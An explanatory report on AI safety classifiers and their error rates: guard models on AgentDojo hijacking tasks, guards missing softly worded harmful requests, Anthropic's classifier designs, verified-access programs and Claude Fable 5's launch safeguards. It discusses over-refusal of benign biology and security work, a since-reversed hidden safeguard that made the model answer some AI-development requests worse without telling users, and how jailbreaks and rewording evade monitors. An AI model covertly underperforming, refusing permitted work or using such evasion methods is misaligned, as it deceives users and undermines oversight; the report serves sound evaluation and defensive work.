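Errors are harder to measure for AI agents, which carry out a task as a series of actions, because a blocked agent may do something different next. A record of past actions therefore doesn't show what would have happened with the classifier switched on. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that includes text planted to hijack the agent. A second AI model acted as a gate, scoring each action the agent proposed and blocking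 those at or above a threshold. Over 949 runs, successful hijackings fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78% of all proposed actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In the office tasks, no hijacking succeeded even without the gate, yet the gate cut the share completed from 26% to 16%.

Ray then reran 389 of the cases in matched pairs, with and without the gate. The gate stopped 34 hijackings that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the gate was on, apparently because a block led the agent to act differently. A second gate that blocked much less prevented 29 hijackings and introduced 22. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, an operator who only scored old logs would have credited the second gate with the hijackings it prevented without seeing those it introduced. For agents, the number of finished tasks is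 a better measure of the harm from false positives than the number of blocked actions, because the agent may work around many of the blocks.

### What the classifier adds to the model's own refusals

Researchers usually measure misses by running the classifier over a benchmark of harmful requests and counting those it fails to flag. This count includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. Anthropic's 2025 test avoided the problem by trying the same jailbreaks with and without classifiers. The model alone stopped 14% of them, so the classifiers could help only with the other 86%. If the 4.4% that worked despite the classifiers all came from that group, the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks they needed to stop.

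Karne looked at the same question for open guard models and found much worse results. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had an AI model rewrite each one in indirect, direct and blunt versions that all asked for the same thing. Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model helped at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones.

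Both the monitors and the model were less likely to treat a request as harmful when its wording was softer. Karne tested four text guards and three detectors that read Gemma's internal activity, setting each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat. The table shows how many of the indirect requests each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered |
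|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor did better on the requests that the model refused than on those it answered, by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.4, so an ordinary benchmark can be misleading. Llama Guard 3 missed 6% of the blunt requests, nearly all of which Gemma refused by itself, but it missed 96% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

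Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. At a 1% false-positive rate, the four text guards each missed between 153 and 321 of these requests. When Karne lowered the thresholds until the guards flagged up to 10% of benign prompts, they still missed more than a third of the 344 on average, although WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39. All seven monitors combined, at a joint false-positive rate of 1%, missed 184 requests, more than the best single guard did.

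Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request, and both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344. This suggests that most of the indirect requests were not just milder requests that the model was right to answer and the guards were right to let pass. The refused and answered requests in the table are different, however, so the guards may have caught the refused ones because they were worse. The gap persisted within each of eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the four text guards, but this only partly addresses the problem, since requests within a category can also differ in severity.

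The study is also limited to single-message requests in English. Two human checkers nearly always agreed that the three versions asked for the same thing, but they often couldn't tell the direct version from the blunt one. A repeat with a second model, Qwen3-32B, gave smaller ratios, from 1.0 to 3.4 for the indirect requests. The study didn't test the large commercial monitors that Anthropic or OpenAI run, so the size of the gap in those systems is unknown.

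Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. This is slightly overstated, because a model may refuse a request eight times and comply on the ninth, and the operator can also learn something from a flag about the account that sent the request. But the main point holds, and it is easy to act on. Testers can run the same harmful requests through the model without the classifier, then report the classifier's miss rate on the ones the model answers.

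Zhang and colleagues placed a guard, WildGuard, in front of two open models and recorded which component produced each refusal. Anyone who runs the system can count this exactly, because a blocked request never reaches the model and the guard replies with a fixed, recognisable message. In each test, they sent 100 disguised harmful requests. The guard blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals.

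The guard's share of refusals depended heavily on what it could read. When the harmful request was in a part of the input that WildGuard doesn't process, the guard blocked nothing and the model produced every refusal. When the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 of 100 and its share rose to 99%. No real defender sees the plain request, but test software often stores it beside the disguised one, so an evaluator can feed it to the guard by accident. In one comparison, the models behind two guards appeared about equally safe, with 100 and 91 refusals out of 100, but a guard had produced 99 of the 100 refusals in the first system and none of the 91 in the second.

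A guard's share of the refusals can overstate the protection it adds. In the tests with disguised requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 attacks, but the attack success rate was only 9 to 20 percentage points lower than for the unguarded models. Many of the blocked attacks would evidently have failed anyway. Zhang and colleagues caution against relying on the exact size of their results, which come from only 100 prompts per test and two target models.

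The same reasoning applies to false positives. If the model would have refused a harmless question on its own, loosening the classifier won't help the user who asked it. Despite its small sample, the 2025 figure of 0.38 points is useful because it estimates the refusals that the classifiers added.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar traffic

Karne's main comparisons use thresholds that give a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Karne also applied these thresholds to benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection, and they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of them. An operator who tuned a guard on WildChat but served users like those in LMSYS-Chat-1M would wrongly block 2 to 3.6 times as many prompts as planned.

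Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS prompts were looser, flagging only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, and looser thresholds miss more. Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 requests described above with its LMSYS threshold, compared with 245 with its WildChat threshold. A developer could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 1% for either version.

Even these are flag rates, not strictly false positive rates. To make the WildChat pool benign, Karne dropped conversations that carried a toxicity flag, along with very long messages and duplicates, but nobody read all 10,000 prompts. If 20 harmful prompts remained and a guard that flagged 1% of the pool caught them all, 20 of its 100 flags would be correct.

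Miss rates don't transfer reliably between datasets either. Ray ran Llama Guard 3 with its standard safe-or-unsafe verdict on two sets of material for AI agents. On 60 hand-picked actions, it missed 15% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the legitimate actions. On AgentDojo's instructions, it missed 46% of the planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' own. A buyer who saw only the false-block rates would think the guard performed about equally well on both.

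The sets are small. AgentDojo supplied 35 planted instructions, so the 54% could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. The labels are also open to question, because the benchmark counts any instruction planted by an attacker as a violation, regardless of its content. An instruction to send a payment may look innocent without the history that shows who wrote it. AI judges from seven companies agreed with one another more than they agreed with the benchmark's labels. Some of Llama Guard's misses may therefore be cases that no classifier could have caught from the text it received. Either way, an operator can't rely on a guard built to recognise harmful content to recognise an unauthorised instruction.

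### Who bears the false positives

An average rate does not show who gets flagged. The clearest measurements concern biologists. Weidener and colleagues, of the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. The benign version involves an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. In May 2026 they sent each of the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times per model.

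The models differed widely in how many benign prompts they refused. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6%, and GPT-5.5 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third. None of the remaining 13 models refused more than 6%, and several refused none. Refusals also varied with the task. Together, the four Claude models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme.

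Biologists increasingly run models in automated pipelines, and Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step halts the whole run. Grok 4.20's benign refusal rate is 3.0%. If each step in a 20-step run carried an independent 3% risk of refusal, 46% of runs would fail. This calculation is also an illustration, and real refusals would cluster by topic.

These figures measure over-refusal by the whole service, not false positives by a classifier. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited its safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of a filter with a few standard replies, but they couldn't see from outside whether a classifier or the model had declined. The researchers also counted refusals in two slightly different ways, which changes GPT-5.5's refusal rate on benign prompts by about a percentage point. Each benign rate is based on only 47 distinct prompts, which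 the researchers repeated.

A low refusal rate isn't good in itself. Llama 3.3 70B refused none of the benign prompts, but it also refused only 1 of 75 attempts to get help with 15 explicitly harmful tasks. To score how well a model separates benign prompts from dual-use ones, Weidener and colleagues subtract its refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts, a measure known as Youden's J. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.23, down from 0.67 for Opus 4.6, because it refused more than twice as many benign prompts, while both models refused 100% of the dual-use prompts. Since Opus 4.6 was already at 100%, though, these prompts couldn't have shown an improvement in catching dangerous requests.

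The measure also counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct. One such prompt is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards an antidote. A scientist working on antidotes would call that refusal a false positive, while a company worried about toxins might call it a success. They disagree about what the policy should be, so better statistics can't settle the question.

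For security staff, the best available comparison is still the tenfold gap found with Google DeepMind's probe between harmless security questions and ordinary coding requests. Speakers of less-resourced languages could face a similar gap, but none of these studies provides a false-positive rate for them. Only 46% of Karne's WildChat prompts were in English. A guard that wrongly flagged 0.2% of the English prompts and 1.7% of the rest would still have an overall false-positive rate of about 1% and pass the test.

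## Sparing legitimate users without loosening the threshold

Raising the threshold is the quickest way to help users the classifier wrongly flags, but it also lets more attacks through. An operator can instead build a more accurate classifier, respond less severely to flagged requests, or find out who its users are and relax the safeguards only for some of them.

### A more accurate classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, began with the exchange classifier, which checks a reply together with the request that prompted it. This helps against attackers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. A classifier that checks only the request may miss the harm, but the model usually has to reassemble the pieces to answer, and the exchange classifier can detect the result. Four attacks on the older design, which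 checked requests and replies separately, got answers to all eight forbidden test questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to develop. Only one attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

Using a larger classifier to check both sides of the conversation increased compute by half. Cunningham and colleagues reduced that compute by a factor of 5.4, partly through general engineering and partly by screening traffic first with a smaller classifier. The smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed all the traffic.

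They replaced it with a probe, which reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

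The probe scores a reply while the model is still writing it, and one flag cuts off the rest, so a brief spike in the score could cut short a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training. They also penalised the probe heavily for confidently scoring a harmless reply as harmful, but hardly at all for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless.

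In the final system, the probe reads all the traffic. If its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means an even chance of harm and negative numbers mean harm is unlikely. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, or about an 88% chance of harm, and the larger classifier gives it −4, or about 2%. The larger classifier's score brings the combined score down to −0.7, or about 33%.

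Combining the probe with the larger classifier works because they tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, their rankings of the worst exchanges matched less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers. With each system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone, so combining them improved accuracy.

### Why the probe can afford false positives

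During a month of shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, that is about 5,500 escalations and 50 flags, so about 99% of the escalations would not have changed what the user received. If the probe had blocked by itself at the same threshold, it would have refused all 5,500. A wrong escalation uses only a little computing time, so under the cost rule the probe's threshold can be very strict.

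The probe's threshold also needs to be strict, because the larger classifier only checks what the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 99% of attacks and the combined score catches 90% of those, the system catches about 89% of all attacks. If the probe escalated only 80%, the system could catch at most 80%, however good the larger classifier was.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by refusal rate and by the results of red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if attackers used it to get more than five of the eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

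| System | Refusal rate on live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | Number found | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 | 150 |
| Two-stage screening | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 | 3.5 |

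At these rates, the final system would refuse 500 requests in a million, 140 more than the earlier two-stage system, but it needs about an eighth as much computing. Some of the gap in refusals may come from differences in traffic, since each rate comes from the period when that system was running.

It's less clear that the final system is safer than the two before it. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the earlier two-stage system's rate, they would have expected to find 1.7, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest design's rate, the chance of finding so few was about 12%. The campaigns also differed, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the payments and replaced four of the eight questions partway through.

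Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate fell 87% compared with 2025, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table gives 0.073% for the older design. The 0.38% counts only the refusals that the original classifiers added in the 2025 sample, at the thresholds Anthropic used then. The 0.073% is the share of live queries refused by a new version of that design, which Cunningham and colleagues built and set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The drop from 0.073% is about 32%, so much of the 87% may reflect different thresholds and ways of counting.

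Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused. The difference matters little in practice, since refusals of harmless queries can't exceed total refusals.

A more accurate system still has weak points. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and its score makes up more than half of the final one, so scientists may benefit less than other users. Experts working outside the paid red-teaming program, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks that worked across the questions on the earlier two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues learned that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifiers work, and a system with more parts has more places for bugs. A company that rents its model from another developer usually can't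 read the activations, so it can't build a probe.

Developers can also reduce false positives by changing which uses they allow. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. This helps security researchers, but it can also help attackers. The part of the reduction that comes from this looser policy is not evidence that the classifier became more accurate.

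### Training the model to suit the classifier

The error rates depend on the model's replies as well as on the classifier. The classifier makes many of its mistakes on replies that score close to the threshold. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that the common practice of rewarding a model for avoiding the filter makes this worse. The model then tends to produce replies that score just below the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable.

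The argument uses a simple model in which the system blocks a reply when t, the probability that the reply is harmful, is at or above the threshold. A reply that gets through gives the user a benefit of u, and a harmful one does 1 unit of harm to society, so letting a reply through has an expected value of u − t. Blocking a harmless reply reduces the user's welfare by λ, so blocking a reply has an expected value of −(1 − t)λ.

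With a threshold of 0.5 and u and λ both equal to 1, a reply with a 5% chance of being harmful is worth 0.95, and one with a 49% chance is worth 0.51. At 51%, the system blocks the reply and the value drops to −0.49, because the reply had a 49% chance of being harmless. At 95%, the value rises to −0.05. The worst outcomes are around the threshold, so Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, trains the model to avoid that region by rewarding useful replies that the classifier can classify with confidence.

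The tests of the method covered four open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, using Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the filter and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Replies became less harmful on all four models, and on one with 7 billion parameters the average harmfulness score fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness rose slightly on two models, and the changes on the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. On this evidence, the method mainly reduces harm without making replies less helpful, and does less to spare users false positives. The extra protection could perhaps let operators loosen the threshold, though they would have to measure how far.

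The method can also go wrong. When Ball and Haupt removed the reward for usefulness, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness score fell from 2.13 to 1.40. A refusal is very easy to classify as safe, so the outputs of a model that always refuses score well away from the threshold.

The reward in the main experiment also departs from the theory. In the theory, a harmless reply is worth more than a harmful one that the filter blocks. The reward formula omits a constant for blocked replies, so a blatantly harmful reply earns more than an equally useful harmless one. Harmfulness scores still fell, but they measure the model and the filter together. A model trained this way might be more dangerous than it was before training if the filter failed.

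### What a flagged user gets instead

A false positive does less damage if the user still gets something useful. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less able to help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. The fallback to Opus 5 made the broad block at launch less disruptive, since a student with a homework question would still get an answer.

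The cost rule from the section on choosing a threshold changes slightly under fallback. Let d be what a legitimate user loses by getting the weaker model's answer, and let C_W be the expected harm if an attacker gets it. Falling back is at least as cheap as letting the request through when

p ≥ d / (d + C_FN − C_W).

In the earlier example, where a miss was 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off was 0.1%. If fallback harms a legitimate user only a tenth as much as a block, and the weaker model is useless to an attacker, the cut-off falls to 0.01%, so the operator can justify flagging requests that are a tenth as likely to be harmful.

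Under the formula, falling back prevents hardly any harm if the weaker model helps an attacker almost as much as the stronger one, because C_W is then close to C_FN. Developers keep improving their weaker models, so a fallback that was safe last year may need checking again.

Fallback also helps least when users need the stronger model. A drug developer who pays for Fable 5 because it is better at biology loses that advantage when a request falls back to a weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. In *Expanding support for scientists*, it told biology and chemistry researchers that they would still be limited to Opus-class models for now.

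The model can also give a partial answer, which explains the general subject but leaves out the steps that would make it dangerous. Ball and Haupt describe one training method for this, safe-completions, which Yuan and colleagues developed for GPT-5. It penalises replies that break the policy and rewards help that stays within it. According to Ball and Haupt, it made GPT-5 safer on dual-use questions and more helpful overall.

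A partial answer works well for a reader who wanted only the general explanation. It does little for a penetration tester who needs a working exploit, because the model leaves the exploit out. An attacker may also combine partial answers to many narrow questions. And a broad classifier may still block a safe answer because it is about a dangerous subject.

A clear reason is even easier to provide. A user who knows that a cybersecurity classifier fired can rephrase the request, switch models or apply for an exemption. Without a reason, people may not even know whom to complain to. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* has to explain to users of the coding tool that the blocks they run into come from Anthropic, not Cursor. But an operator that revealed the classifier's score, or the phrase that raised it, would save an attacker many attempts. Naming just the subject area tells legitimate users most of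 what they need and gives attackers little they couldn't guess.

Appeals are slow, but one successful appeal can cover all of a person's later requests, so they make most sense for people whose work triggers the classifier every day. Anthropic's program for security professionals began much like this, with a form called *Cyber Use Case* that let anyone who thought the company was blocking legitimate security work ask it to adjust the safeguards.

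### Verified access

Under verified access, the operator checks who a user is and what they do, then loosens the safeguards for that user and keeps them strict for everyone else. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) originally had a single level of access, but the company divided it into three tiers in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
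| Who can apply | Security staff, open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Penetration-testing firms and in-house teams that attack their own systems | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids |
| What it allows | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques |
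| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Approval for cybersecurity work does not change the restrictions on biology. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work while it refines the safeguards.

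Approval covers only certain uses. In an email from before the tiers, which one applicant posted online, Anthropic limited the looser safeguards to the uses the applicant had described and reserved the right to narrow or withdraw them (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). Under the current rules, approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the model for its customers has to apply again for each service.

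Applicants give up privacy and accept extra obligations. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic keeps the data from approved accounts to monitor them for misuse. Red Team applicants must confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic. To qualify without a recognised accreditation, a smaller testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. A new firm run by two talented people without certificates would probably not qualify.

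Anthropic runs a newer equivalent for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic developed access to Mythos-class models for this work in partnership with the US government. OpenAI's scheme for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber.

### The complaints and the reasons

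In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one and then hit a safeguard. He objected to waiting several business days for an exemption, handing over an ID and giving up protections for his company's data, all with no guarantee of approval. He switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the problem, fixed it and checked the fix.

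Anthropic's rules treat two parts of his work differently. Anthropic says that anyone can use its generally available models to review code and patch known problems, so if Claude stopped when it reached the fix, that was probably a false positive by the company's own standard. But proving that a vulnerability is real can mean attacking it, and Anthropic asks people to verify themselves for that kind of work. An engineer fixing a bug does both in the same afternoon and has little reason to notice when he moves from one to the other.

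Complaints about the delays are fair. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for someone responding to a break-in, and Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get access to that tier while they wait. Applying before an emergency is sensible, but that doesn't help people who discover the program only when they are blocked.

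Anthropic says that a separate company, Persona, collects and holds applicants' IDs and selfies, and that contracts limit how its partners may use the data. This keeps the documents off Anthropic's systems, but they could still leak, and applicants have to trust a company they didn't choose.

In another October version of the program's page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic explains that it insists on keeping data so that it can detect misuse by people it has already approved. This is a good argument, because an applicant may lie, an employee may turn malicious, or a thief may steal the account. In each case the account keeps its looser safeguards, and a single request may look no different from the work Anthropic approved. Reviewers have a better chance of noticing the misuse if they can see the account's activity over time.

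Anthropic has relaxed this rule. Organisations with zero data retention (an agreement that Anthropic won't store their data) were once ineligible, but they can now join without giving it up if they already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Techtipsy's claim that applicants forfeit any exemption is therefore too broad. Anthropic is also preparing a system that it says will store data in infrastructure the customer controls. That addresses the objection of a large company with confidential code, but an independent researcher on an ordinary plan still has to accept retention.

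Some applicants will fail for reasons that have little to do with their honesty. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk of it being compelled to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable if an approved account can produce exploits, but a legitimate defender may remain under the strict safeguards because of the country they work in, however many documents they provide.

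The engineer's broadest objection is that the restrictions burden only honest people, because criminals don't apply for approval and instead use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The strength of this objection depends on the task. If an open model does the job equally well, as GLM 5.3 apparently did for him, blocking the request on a stronger model prevents little harm and drives away a customer. If only the strongest models can do it, the block denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. A developer can test this by giving open models the same tasks, and the results should influence which requests it restricts.

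### When two requests read the same

Verified access still loosens the threshold for the people who get it, and using that looser threshold for everyone would let in many more attackers. Limiting the looser threshold to verified users makes sense because a classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish between two people who send the same one.

Suppose 100 people ask for help with the same exploit, and one of them intends to use it on a hospital. The classifier gives all 100 requests the same score, so the operator can either block 99 legitimate requests or let the attacker through. More training data or a better probe won't change this. But if the operator has verified 90 of the 99 legitimate users, it can allow their requests and block the remaining ten. False positives fall from 99 to 9, and the attacker is still blocked unless they also got verified.

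The same point holds in terms of odds. After reading a request, the odds that it is harmful are

odds for this user before reading it × (how often harmful users send it / how often legitimate users send it).

A text classifier can estimate the second factor. If harmful and legitimate users send the request equally often, that factor is 1, and the odds depend entirely on what the operator knows about the user.

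Many requests for help with biology could come from either legitimate researchers or a weapons program. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Attackers can exploit this overlap by describing their projects as ordinary research.

Knowing who the user is may not be enough either. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern, but it couldn't be certain whether the people involved intended harm. Those in Anthropic's published case studies were working scientists, so checking their profession might well have cleared them.

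Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed the researchers' accounts because they had both got around geographic restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work. A request for help with a grant proposal would have looked legitimate by itself, and only the accounts' wider activity gave Anthropic grounds to act.

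An operator that judges users by their history can also misjudge them. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist worried that, under safeguards like those Fable 5 had at launch, a past interest in biology could be enough to get every later question refused. A working biologist can't avoid having that history. Anthropic would need a way to distinguish it from the history of someone gathering information for a weapon, which may contain many of the same questions.

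## Claude Fable 5: safeguards tightened and narrowed in public, 2026

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 four times in the model's first three months, twice because of complaints or an attack and twice to reduce false positives. It announced every change, but quantified the effect on users only for the two that reduced false positives. For the last change alone, it also published results comparing how well the old and new safeguards stopped harmful requests.

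### 9 June: launch with most biology blocked

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of security organisations. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled the request instead, and Anthropic told the user.

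The cybersecurity classifiers were strict because of what the model could do without them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes in Anthropic's tests to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions. It was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because it expected well-resourced attackers and partly because of results like one from a gene-therapy test. In that test, Mythos-class models, which had not been trained for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it could build a more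 precise safeguard.

The company said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but the rate could be much higher for particular groups. If 2% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, they would account for less than half of the 5%, yet a biologist would hardly ever get an answer from Fable 5.

Security staff had a similar complaint. According to an article on longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the security-training organisation SANS found in early tests that routine defensive tasks were being sent to Opus 4.8. The article suggests that, if wider testing confirmed this, the classifiers might be detecting the subject of cybersecurity and doing little to separate benign from malicious work.

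Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported security experts' warnings that the safeguards might be too weak. Anthropic said that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But SC Media reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak for single questions about discovering and exploiting software flaws in a few hours. After about two days, the institute had extended the method to malicious tasks with several steps, though it didn't complete a long attack. It cautioned that its testing window was short and its methods new, so the time it took doesn't measure how strong the safeguards were.

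Both complaints could be justified, because a classifier that reacts mainly to the subject of a request will block many defenders and still miss an attacker who can disguise the subject.

### The safety margin

With a safety margin, the classifier allows only requests that look very clearly safe. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. After the model returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block. The list sorts requests into four categories, summarised here from Anthropic's post.

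| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
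| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, although some fall within the margin |

The categories cover work done by both well-meaning and malicious people. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but it prohibits them because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage. For the high-risk activities, it says legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission.

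A margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose clearly harmful requests score at least 0.8, ambiguous ones score between 0.5 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. An attacker who finds a wording that lowers the score by 0.4 can bring a harmful request from 0.8 down to 0.4 and get it through. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.2, the same wording no longer works, but the classifier also blocks every benign request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

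Those scores are invented. Anthropic illustrates its margin with diagrams but doesn't say how it sets the size. It could lower the threshold, as in the example, or train the classifier to block some benign requests. Outsiders would see the same result either way, so if blocks later fall, they can't tell which of the two Anthropic has changed.

Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks are narrow, and that a narrow jailbreak often unlocks only something in the margin, where the harm is small. The argument depends on how broad the jailbreak is relative to the margin, because one that unlocks an entire class of behaviour crosses the margin however wide it is.

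### 10 June: Anthropic gives up a hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users couldn't see. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". The examples, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted, included building the systems that train a large model and designing the chips that run it. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself rather than fall back to another model, but it would answer less well than it could, without telling the user.

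According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the card listed three ways Anthropic could do this: alter the prompt, push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or retrain a small number of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The reaction was much stronger than those numbers would suggest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the policy "appalling", and Understanding AI reported fears that it would stop academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest. A researcher who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development could have published a wrong result with no way to know it was wrong. On the evening of 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic gave in to the criticism and said that flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that developers would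 receive a reason.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, which had let it ship quickly "with very few false positives".

The reasoning is sound but limited. With a visible fallback, an attacker can see whether each attempt has worked and keep changing the wording until the classifier stops firing. To make that harder, the operator has to block a wider range of requests than the ones it wants to stop. The statement therefore implies that making the safeguard visible would increase false positives, though Anthropic didn't say so outright or give an estimate.

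A hidden safeguard also removes evidence of its own errors, because users who don't know about a false positive can't complain, appeal or rephrase. The claim of very few false positives therefore rested on Anthropic's own labelling. Hidden errors also do more damage than visible ones. A programmer who is told about a fallback can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer may spend a day building on it.

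Making the safeguard visible did not address objections to the policy behind it. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category, and one critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress.

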